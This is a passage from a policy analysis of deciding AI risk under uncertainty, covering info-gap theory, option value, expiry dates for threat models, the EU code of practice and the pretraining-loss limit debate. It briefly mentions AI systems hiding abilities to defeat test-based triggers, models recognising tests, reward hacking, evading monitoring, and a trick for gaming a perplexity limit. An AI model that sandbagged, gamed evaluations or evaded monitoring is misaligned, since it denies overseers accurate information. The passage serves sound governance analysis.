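The most developed work on choosing without agreed probabilities is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which covers what governments should be able to do in an emergency. Official planning usually starts by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. Britain's national assessment leaves out risks judged less likely than once in 100,000 years, so officials need a probability before they can decide whether to consider a risk. Mengesha and colleagues instead start with a range of crises involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, concentration of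 power and loss of control over AI. They then ask which government capabilities would help in each crisis, such as containing a deployed AI system or coordinating action with other countries.

They then rank the capabilities by several rules. One counts the crises in which a capability helps without serious side effects, another counts only those in which it has no substitute, and another includes only the worst crises. Most of the rules give nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If this result holds up, a government could start preparing before agreeing on how likely the crises are or how cautious to be.

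The agreement between the rules gives only limited support for the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the ranking as tentative. Most of the rules also require a capability to be at least moderately effective, so some agreement was likely. The order changed sharply under the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Containing a deployed system came top, qualifying in 32% of the crises, while mobilising institutions qualified in just 4%. A government that can afford only one of these still has to choose between a capability that often helps a little and one that occasionally stops the crisis.

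*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) looks for the point where a university's rules fail as AI moves from helping with a task to doing it alone. It tests only published documents, so it can reveal gaps in the rules but not whether people follow them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends planning for a range of futures and specifying in advance which developments would show that an assumption was wrong.

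LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, applies similar reasoning to a class of policies. It argues that governments should build up their ability to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about it, because this takes a long time. This is a robust choice in Lempert's sense if the cost is modest. But the essay also assumes that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and someone who thought the opposite might want much stronger measures immediately.

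### How wrong can the estimate be?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a different method, called info-gap decision theory, for people who have an estimate but don't know how far off it might be. They first state the worst result they could accept. The robustness of an option is then the largest error in the estimate that would still leave the result acceptable:

Robustness of a = the largest h for which L(a, p) ≤ the acceptable loss, for every p within h of the estimate

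Suppose the developer estimates p at 0.1% and can accept an expected loss of $100 million a year. The expected loss stays acceptable until p reaches 1% without safeguards, or 3% with them. Using safeguards is therefore the more robust choice, and the developer can conclude this without saying how likely any value of p is.

The answer depends on the acceptable loss. If the developer can accept a loss of only $45 million, leaving out the safeguards is acceptable up to p = 0.45%, but including them is acceptable only up to p = 0.25%, because they cost $40 million. Info-gap therefore favours leaving them out. If the acceptable loss is above $50 million, it favours including them.

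The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the method's most persistent critic, argues that it is a version of Wald's worst-case rule, applied only near an estimate that may, by the theory's own premise, be badly wrong. In the $45 million case, leaving out the safeguards is the more robust choice near 0.1%. An analyst who compared only the two robustness figures would miss that, at p = 2%, leaving them out costs $200 million, against $80 million with them.

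Ben-Haim replies that Wald's rule requires someone to know how bad the worst case is, and often nobody does. Info-gap shows how much error each option can tolerate and leaves people to judge whether that is enough. This defence is fair when there is no reason to single out a value far from the estimate. The developer has such a reason, because it already suspects that one route to the catastrophe may be much easier than it looks. It would do better to spread its test cases over the whole range, as in robust decision making.

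### Do these rules hide probabilities?

Bayesians object that people who use these rules still rely on probabilities implicitly when they choose which scenarios to include. Suppose someone on the board describes a future in which the safeguards block research that would have stopped a natural epidemic, at a cost of $300 million. Under Wald's rule, the board should now leave the safeguards out, however far-fetched the story is. The board will probably want to exclude this scenario as too unlikely, which is a judgement about probability.

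Counting futures has the same problem. In the table of six futures, the safeguards are better in three and worse in three. If the analyst adds two more futures with p = 0.2%, leaving out the safeguards becomes the better choice in five of eight, even though there is no new evidence. Mengesha and colleagues count crises without weighting them, which gives each one the same weight. They chose the more severe when several crises fitted the same description.

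Savage's regret rule can also reverse a choice between two options when a third is added, even if the third is rejected. Suppose the developer could also launch a riskier version of its product, which would gain $100 million a year if p is 0.1% and lose $300 million if p is 2%. Under the rule, the developer would reject this version, because its largest regret is $220 million. But adding it to the options raises the largest regret of the safeguards to $142 million, while the figure for no safeguards stays at $120 million, so the developer would switch to no safeguards. Someone who maximises expected value with fixed probabilities would never reverse a choice for this reason.

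Defenders of these methods can fairly reply that it is usually easier to agree that something is plausible than to agree on its probability. Analysts can also make the choice of scenarios less arbitrary. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of the US government's 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities based on them towards terrorism. Their remedy was to settle in advance on three features of a crisis, such as whether anyone intended it, and include every combination. This doesn't remove the bias, but it lets critics see where it might be. No such scheme can cover a kind of catastrophe that nobody has thought of, which Carpenter and colleagues consider a particular problem for advanced AI.

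Farber defends caution about unknown probabilities more directly. In a classic experiment, people can bet on an urn whose balls are half red and half blue or on one with an unknown mixture of the two. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour they are betting on. This is inconsistent, because anyone who thinks the unknown urn is less than half red must also think it is more than half blue. Farber accepts that this preference may be irrational in a laboratory, where people know what could be in the urn, but argues that outside it, two models that contradict each other are a sign that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may be something neither model includes.

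This is a good reason to look for missing possibilities and assign them some probability, but a weaker reason to decide by the worst case, because the missing possibilities might also count against the precaution. An organisation that uses the worst case for every decision will also spend its money badly, as in the example of the two hazards. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) makes a similar point about basing decisions on extreme values instead of averages.

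The two sides disagree less in practice than they appear to in argument. A Bayesian would willingly judge whether the chance of the bad case is above 21%, and board members who dislike probabilities need only make that one rough comparison. Lempert's method is a good way to find which comparison to make when dozens of quantities are uncertain.

### What US agencies should do

American agencies face this problem when they justify new rules. In 2003 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Circular A-4, its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Under the circular, an agency may present several scenarios when the science is too uncertain to assign probabilities, along with any information that might help show which is most likely. The agency should also consider doing more research before it makes the rule.

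Farber, who gives runaway AI as an example of an unprecedented catastrophe, criticises the circular for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them. An agency could describe a catastrophe in a paragraph and then base its decision on the harms it could count.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed several principles for catastrophic risks. The mildest only requires regulators to take unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger one requires them to pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and the strongest requires them to try to eliminate the worst case. More recently, he has supported Wald's rule, with limits, for some catastrophic risks. Farber considers that rule too blunt when precaution is very expensive or means giving up large benefits.

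Farber sees more promise in a rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. An official has to decide which cases are plausible enough to consider and how much weight to give the worst. If one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another $10 billion, an official who puts 30% of the weight on the worse one would treat the harm as $3.7 billion. Farber likes the rule because it needs only simple arithmetic and makes the value judgement visible to elected officials instead of hiding it in a technical model.

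For the developer, the rule favours the safeguards whenever the weight on the worst case is above 21%. This matches the switch point for the probability of the bad case, because with only two cases the weight acts as a probability. A Bayesian would question setting the weight to anything other than that probability. With more than two cases, the rule also leaves out all but the best and worst, so an agency could change the result by redefining which cases count as plausible.

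The Council on Environmental Quality once required agencies to analyse the worst case when an environmental impact statement lacked important information. In 1986 it replaced this requirement with a rule that still covered unlikely catastrophes, but only those with credible scientific support. Legal Planet's *Confronting Uncertainty Under NEPA* (2009) calls the newer rule reasonably sensible but says it gives agencies too little guidance. The post recommends that agencies discuss conflicting models and explicitly consider the chance that their own model is wrong. Farber wanted OMB to use the newer rule as a template, partly because agencies and courts already knew how to apply it.

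The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) advised the Environmental Protection Agency to match its methods to the kind of uncertainty. It recommended statistics where data are plentiful, expert judgement where data are sparse, and scenarios with robust decision making where uncertainty is deep. It also warned against devoting extensive resources to analysing an uncertainty that has little bearing on the decision.

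Agencies now have less guidance than when Farber wrote. OMB issued a new version of the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 text. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations later that year, including the rule Farber had hoped to copy.

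## Delay, irreversible choices and models that go out of date

Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider doing more research before they make a rule, but research takes time. The developer's test was worth $14.3 million a year (its EVSI) before counting any delay. Suppose the test postpones the release by four weeks, and each week costs $5 million in lost profits and customer benefits, after subtracting the harm and safeguard costs avoided by not releasing. The wait then costs $20 million, so the developer should not wait, even if the test is free. At $5 million a week, even a free test is worth waiting for only if the result arrives within about 20 days.

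The developer can do better by releasing the system with the safeguards on while it runs the test. If the result is clear, it drops the safeguards four weeks into the year instead of at the start. This keeps 48/52 of the test's value, about $13.2 million, without delaying the release.

This calculation assumes that costs and harms accrue evenly over the year and that the developer can stop paying for the safeguards at any time. If it had to pay for a year of safeguards in advance, a clear result in week five would save nothing until the following year. The developer could also release without safeguards and add them if the test raised a flag. During the four weeks, that would cost about $1 million more on average than starting with the safeguards on, and $9.2 million more in the bad case.

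A test can also end early. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has released a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. A developer in a hurry could sometimes stop even sooner, if no plausible further result would move its estimate past the point where its decision would change.

The losses from delay are often harder to estimate than $5 million a week. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recounts two delays at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos model from February to June 2026. In November the company said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The post objects that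 nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or judge when the work is finished. Outsiders also can't check how much a developer loses by waiting, and a developer eager to release has good reason to overstate the loss.

### Keeping a choice open

Releasing with the safeguards on works well because the developer can change its mind. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently worked out the value of this flexibility. People who leave a valley undeveloped this year can still build on it next year, but once they build, they cannot restore it. If they expect to learn more about the valley's value, leaving it alone has an additional benefit, called option value. Henry showed that decision-makers who replace uncertain values with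 averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

For an AI developer, the clearest irreversible choice is to publish a system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download and run it, and the developer can't recall the copies or force users to keep the safeguards. Suppose publishing would gain the developer $20 million a year more than running the system as its own service, but would rule out safeguards. The expected yearly loss from publishing would be $67 million − $20 million = $47 million, compared with $53.4 million for the service with safeguards, so publishing looks better by $6.4 million.

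Now suppose the developer will learn p by the end of the first year. If it has kept the system to itself, it can publish when p is 0.1%, for a net gain of $10 million, and keep the safeguards when p is 2%, for a loss of $80 million. The average loss in the second year is $17 million.

| | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $47 million | $47 million | $94 million |
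| Run as a service, learn p, then choose | $53.4 million | $17 million | $70.4 million |

Waiting costs $6.4 million in the first year and is worth $30 million in the second, all of which comes from learning. If these figures were right, a developer that expected to know no more in a year should publish now. Waiting is worthwhile here if the chance of getting an answer within the year is better than about one in five, so anyone who asks for a delay should be able to say what they expect to find out.

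### When waiting cannot be undone

Option value does not always favour caution. Robert Pindyck (2000) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that acting and waiting can both have irreversible consequences. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early, but nobody can recover the money spent on a power plant's filters if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

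The effects of delay can be just as permanent. Suppose a developer's system is very good at finding software flaws. Defenders with early access could fix the flaws before criminals get an equivalent system. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the head start is now about six months, a three-month study of whether to give defenders access would use up half of it.

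In this case the cautious choice may be to release the system to vetted defenders straight away. The developer can withdraw their access if something goes wrong and decide about public release later. This assumes the defenders keep the system secure, because a stolen copy is as hard to recall as a published one.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make the same kind of choice for a whole industry. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. The latest edition, from 2026, attributes the dilemma to AI systems improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

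A proposal from November 2026 shows how an early rule could go wrong. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. The omission is large, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A law that limited only loss would have missed that increase, and might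 have pushed developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring a high standard of evidence before regulating can block the rules that would produce that evidence. Developers hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for strong evidence of danger before requiring disclosure could wait a very long time.

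The two sides are mostly talking about different measures. A duty to report test results costs little, is fairly easy to repeal and is likely to produce evidence, so the case for waiting is weak. The case for waiting is stronger when the measure is a permanent limit tied to one number. The most difficult cases are measures that would be hard to reverse but are meant to prevent permanent harm. In those cases a government has to compare probabilities and losses, as the developer does. Writing an end date into the law can make a measure easier to reverse, though legislatures sometimes renew such laws without much thought.

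### A forecast that failed within months

Waiting for evidence is also less useful when the evidence soon goes out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest hacking test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

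The models had to take administrative control of the network's research section. They started with network access but no login details or hints, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also lists the conditions that made the task easier:

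- AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking.
- Automated defences were running, but no person or AI was responding to the intrusion.
- One important set of Windows protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

So the test does not show that the models could get past a good security team. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, and adds that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

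The cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues fall into that group. They were based on the AI systems of autumn 2025 and covered only the next 12 months, which have now passed. Some of their inputs, such as the cost of a ransomware attack to its victim, may still be sound. The estimates of how much AI helps attackers break into systems and run their code need updating.

AISI's own forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress for some time. It measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then beat that projection too, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes. The difference matters to anyone deciding how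 long a threat model will last, because task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

### Loss as a warning sign

Pretraining loss also began to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all tested on the company's own code. Their paper for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

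Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. If the next review of a threat model were scheduled using the old trend, it would come far too late.

This trend warrants caution. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts that this is so. thezvi also points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

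Loss is therefore a poor input for estimating p, but a large fall in loss is still a good reason to repeat the capability tests, even if nobody can predict the results. Developers have no reason to skip the tests just because loss has stayed steady.

### Setting an expiry date

An expiry date should depend on how far the current estimate is from the switch point and how fast it could get there. Suppose the developer's test gave a clear result and it dropped the safeguards. Its average estimate of p is now about 0.2%, and the switch point is 0.5%. If p doubles at a steady rate as AI systems improve, then:

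Time until the choice changes = doubling time × log₂(switch point ÷ current estimate)

This comes to about eight months if p doubles every six months, and about four if it doubles every three. Nobody knows how fast p doubles, and the length of task that AI can complete is at best a rough guide. Forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI's cyber ability would grow, so the developer should use the fastest rate it considers plausible.

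The developer also needs time to redo the analysis. If it expects the work to take two months and the estimate to hold for four, it should start after two.

For a developer that kept its safeguards, a rising p only strengthens the case for them, but its model can go out of date in another way. The safeguards are worth their $40 million cost if they reduce p by at least 60%, and the developer assumes they reduce it by 80%. Once criminals can download an equally capable system, some of the harm that the safeguards used to prevent will happen anyway. If more than about a quarter of that harm does, the safeguards are no longer worth their cost. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

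### Triggers for reopening the model

Some changes will happen before the model's expiry date, so the developer should also list events that would trigger an early review. For each event, the list should name the part of the model that would need revising.

| Event | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|
| An AI system completes a step that the model assumed would need a skilled person | The chance of that step, and the number of attackers able to attempt it |
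| A freely available system matches the developer's | How much harm the safeguards still prevent |
| Someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards | The same figure, before relying on the safeguards again |
| An attack succeeds by a route that the model leaves out | The allowance for missing routes |
| Pretraining loss or a capability score improves much faster than forecast | The expiry date |

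The developer should reopen its threat model when it has reason to doubt an assumption, without waiting for proof that the assumption is wrong. For example, when OpenAI ran preliminary tests on Astra, it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. That doubt would be enough to reopen any threat model that assumed a lower level.

A developer can reopen a model without rebuilding it. It can first check whether the news could plausibly change its choice. After the Zero Energy result, a threat model that relied on software defences alone to stop intruders would need a new estimate for that step. A model that relied on an alert security team could keep its estimate for the team, because the test didn't include one.

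Triggers depend on someone noticing the event, which may get harder. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A system that hides its abilities could also keep a trigger based on test scores from ever going off. The expiry date is a backstop for changes that nobody detects.

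The date will have little effect unless the developer decides in advance what to do if the new analysis isn't ready by then. A developer that has dropped its safeguards should restore them until the analysis is finished. Four weeks of safeguards cost about $3 million, so the developer also has a reason to finish on time.

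## How AI developers and regulators judge sufficiency

A developer that sets its own stopping rules and expiry dates can also relax them, so regulators have begun to write their own rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice, contains a detailed set. Companies sign the code voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The drafters assumed the chapter would be relevant to only about 5 to 15 developers.

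### What the European code requires

Developers who sign the code must examine at least four dangers before they put a model on the market. These are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of the public or of powerful decision-makers. For each danger, developers write scenarios, model the pathways to harm, test the AI model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of percentages.

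The code does not specify how many scenarios are enough or how finely to divide them. Both must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Developers will often have to use the most advanced methods available, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. A crude model can therefore be enough, as it could for Phillips, but only when its result is very clear.

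The analysis may end once the developer determines that the risks are acceptable. The developer decides this by comparing the model with the risk tiers in its written framework. For the four named dangers, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also include risk estimates. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must restrict the model or keep it off the market, add protections, and repeat the analysis.

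The developer must also leave a safety margin for model improvements after the assessment, tests that understate the danger, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose the developer in the worked example will accept any p below 0.5% and estimates p at 0.2%. If it allows for p to double before the next assessment, it gets 0.4%, which still passes. If it also allows for the true figure to be one and a half times its estimate, it gets 0.6%, which fails. The code does not set the size of the margin, so two developers with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

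The reporting rules are more demanding. The developer must normally send the EU's AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the developer's conclusion and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. A regulator can watch for these conditions even if it cannot check the developer's estimate of p.

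### Capability as a stand-in for risk

The main developers' frameworks are also based on levels of capability. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level". The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, matched capabilities to safeguards. The February 2026 version added regular risk reports, which explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together and include an assessment of the overall risk.

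*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why developers set limits on capability even though risk is what matters. It compares limits on the computing power used in training, on capability and on risk. Computing power is easy to measure early on but is a very rough guide to danger, so the paper recommends using it only to pick out models that need a closer look. Capability is a better guide, and developers can test for it. A limit on risk itself would be the most principled, but estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to settle a decision.

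One proposal is to use risk and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Developers would mainly rely on the capability threshold to make decisions.

Suppose a risk model implies that p is 0.1% when an AI system can complete 20% of the tasks in a hacking test, and that p doubles with every further 10 percentage points. A risk threshold of 0.5% then corresponds to a score of about 43%. If the number of criminals trying to use such systems doubles, p doubles at every score, and the capability threshold should fall to about 33%. The AI system is no more capable than before, so a developer that looked only at test scores would not notice that its threshold was out of date.

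In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found no company that had set a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Since then, the European code has required its signatories to estimate both, and California and New York have defined catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. But estimates like those in the cyberattack models are still too rough to settle a decision, so there is still a good case for relying mainly on capability thresholds.

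Computing power has become an even worse guide. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A threshold at that level would have missed them. The EU presumes that any general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the code's drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years.

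### The release of Mythos

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model shows what a developer may need to know once a model is clearly dangerous. In April 2026 the company, citing a leap in hacking ability, limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

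Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos was capable enough to help an attacker, so its case for general release had to rest on the safeguards. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, it found that Mythos was substantially better at exploiting software flaws, but it was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. Settling that question would probably not have changed the decision to use safeguards, because they were essential if Anthropic was right about the danger and would only have inconvenienced some customers if Anthropic had overestimated it.

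Someone judging the June release would therefore learn more from attempts to get around the safeguards than from another test of hacking ability. Anthropic seems to have kept to this approach. Tech Trenches reports that in November the company was still holding back the general release of some newer models until its classifiers for detecting harmful requests improved.

### Fixed requirements and probabilities

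Touzet and colleagues compared five older industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine estimates of probability with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in specified situations regardless of how likely those situations are.

Aviation shows why an industry might want both a probability target and fixed rules. Koessler and colleagues note that in the United States, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Flight testing alone can't practically confirm this, because 95% confidence would require about 3 billion hours without a single failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the reliability of the parts, and regulators add fixed rules, such as that an airliner must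 be able to keep flying after one engine fails.

Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An analyst can stop refining an estimate if the whole range of plausible values is above the upper limit or below the lower one, because a more precise figure would not change the verdict. If the range falls between the limits, the operator has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which depends on the cost of protections as well as on probability.

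Fixed requirements are harder to apply to an AI model than to an aircraft, which engineers design part by part. AI developers train a model on data and cannot fully explain how it works, so they struggle to guarantee that it will never behave in a particular way. Touzet and colleagues want more research into provably safe AI systems.

Fixed requirements are easier to set for the safeguards around an AI model. One security measure in the European code is to encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and an inspector can check this without estimating any probability. But encryption doesn't stop a paying customer from misusing the AI model, so a developer that met every such requirement would still need a risk model for the remaining routes to harm.

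Touzet and colleagues suggest one way to combine the two approaches. Regulators would require developers to model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. This would work well with reliable estimates, but experts' current estimates can differ by a factor of ten, so the choice of experts could decide whether a system passes.

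### Could a known doubt overturn the conclusion?

A developer can present its reasons for release as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as test results. Every piece of evidence leaves some doubt, so the developer needs a way to tell which doubts matter.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety-critical computer systems, propose asking whether any known doubt could overturn the conclusion. If one could, the developer has to resolve it by finding more evidence or by changing the argument or the system. The developer can leave other doubts unresolved if it records them and judges the remaining risk acceptable.

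Suppose the developer in the worked example dropped its safeguards after a clear result from the test with a 90% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate. It should restore them if the chance of the bad case is above 21%. A reviewer suspects the test is less accurate than the developer thinks.

| If the reviewer is right that | Chance of the bad case after a clear result | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
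| The false alarm rate is 40% | 6.7% | No safeguards |
| The detection rate is 60% | 17.6% | No safeguards |
| Both | 22.2% | Safeguards |

The two doubts together overturn the conclusion, though neither does alone, so a developer that checked them one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. A developer with dozens of doubts could not check every combination, so it should start with those that share a cause. The two doubts here could share one, because a badly designed test might easily have both faults.

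The method covers only doubts that somebody has raised, so a safety case that answers all of them could still contain a flaw of the kind Ord and colleagues warn about. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to the claim that an AI system is not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. It reports that confidence in the claim was hard to quantify, although trying to quantify it could improve the argument.

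Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. A safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe and presents support for it. It is not meant to list all the ways the system could cause harm or to estimate how likely each one is. They recommend building the risk model first and using its results as evidence in the safety case.

### Is one indicator enough?

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 was about a much simpler test, the limits on pretraining loss that Jakub Pachocki had proposed for OpenAI. He named perplexity as the measure, and loss is its logarithm. Loss is attractive because it is a single number that developers already measure, and it may stay informative after AI systems become too capable for today's tests.

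Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lower loss means better prediction. If developers had agreed not to build models with a loss below 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

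Kaplan also explains that pushing developers towards more reinforcement learning on weaker pretrained models would be risky, because flawed training tasks can teach a model to chase rewards in unintended ways. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, its larger models did better, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). This is weak evidence that larger models are safer, because models have also become better at recognising tests.

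Pachocki had already acknowledged that developers use different datasets, that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses advances outside pretraining. He also noted that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. As models approach that floor, a smaller fall in loss will mean a larger gain in intelligence, so equally spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

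In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a developer could evade such a limit by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would seem to be far from the limit. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training.

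They also worry that, while the limit is in force, developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so a thief or a company that broke the agreement could advance very quickly. Another concern is that present models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could build more capable systems despite the limit.

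They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it. A flawed rule that slows development can give safety work more time, and the parties can improve it later. The rule is also harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it uses a concrete number. thezvi similarly thinks perplexity is useful, although it misses "at least half the picture".

The two companies differ less than the headlines suggest, since neither relies on a single indicator. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor. The examples of o3 and GPT-4.5 strongly support combining measures in some such way. Low loss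 can be enough to show that a model needs more analysis, but developers can't rule out that need just because loss is high.

### Who gains from stopping early

The worked example counts harm to everyone. Suppose instead that the developer expects to pay for only 10% of the damage from a catastrophe, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. The $10 billion catastrophe would then cost the developer $1 billion, and the safeguards would save it money only if p were above 5%.

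The developer considers two values of p possible, 0.1% and 2%, and both are below 5%, so even perfect information about p is worth nothing to the company. Its managers could honestly report that further analysis would not change their decision. To society, the same information is worth $22.4 million a year, and the safeguards have an expected net benefit of $13.6 million. A claim that a threat model is good enough therefore means little unless the person making it specifies whose losses count.

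Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Its decision to delay its next training run, which Amodei discussed in a November essay, looks like a case where it did. But the company also judges whether the delay is long enough. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that the company will review the results in January and may extend the delay if it finds them unsatisfactory.

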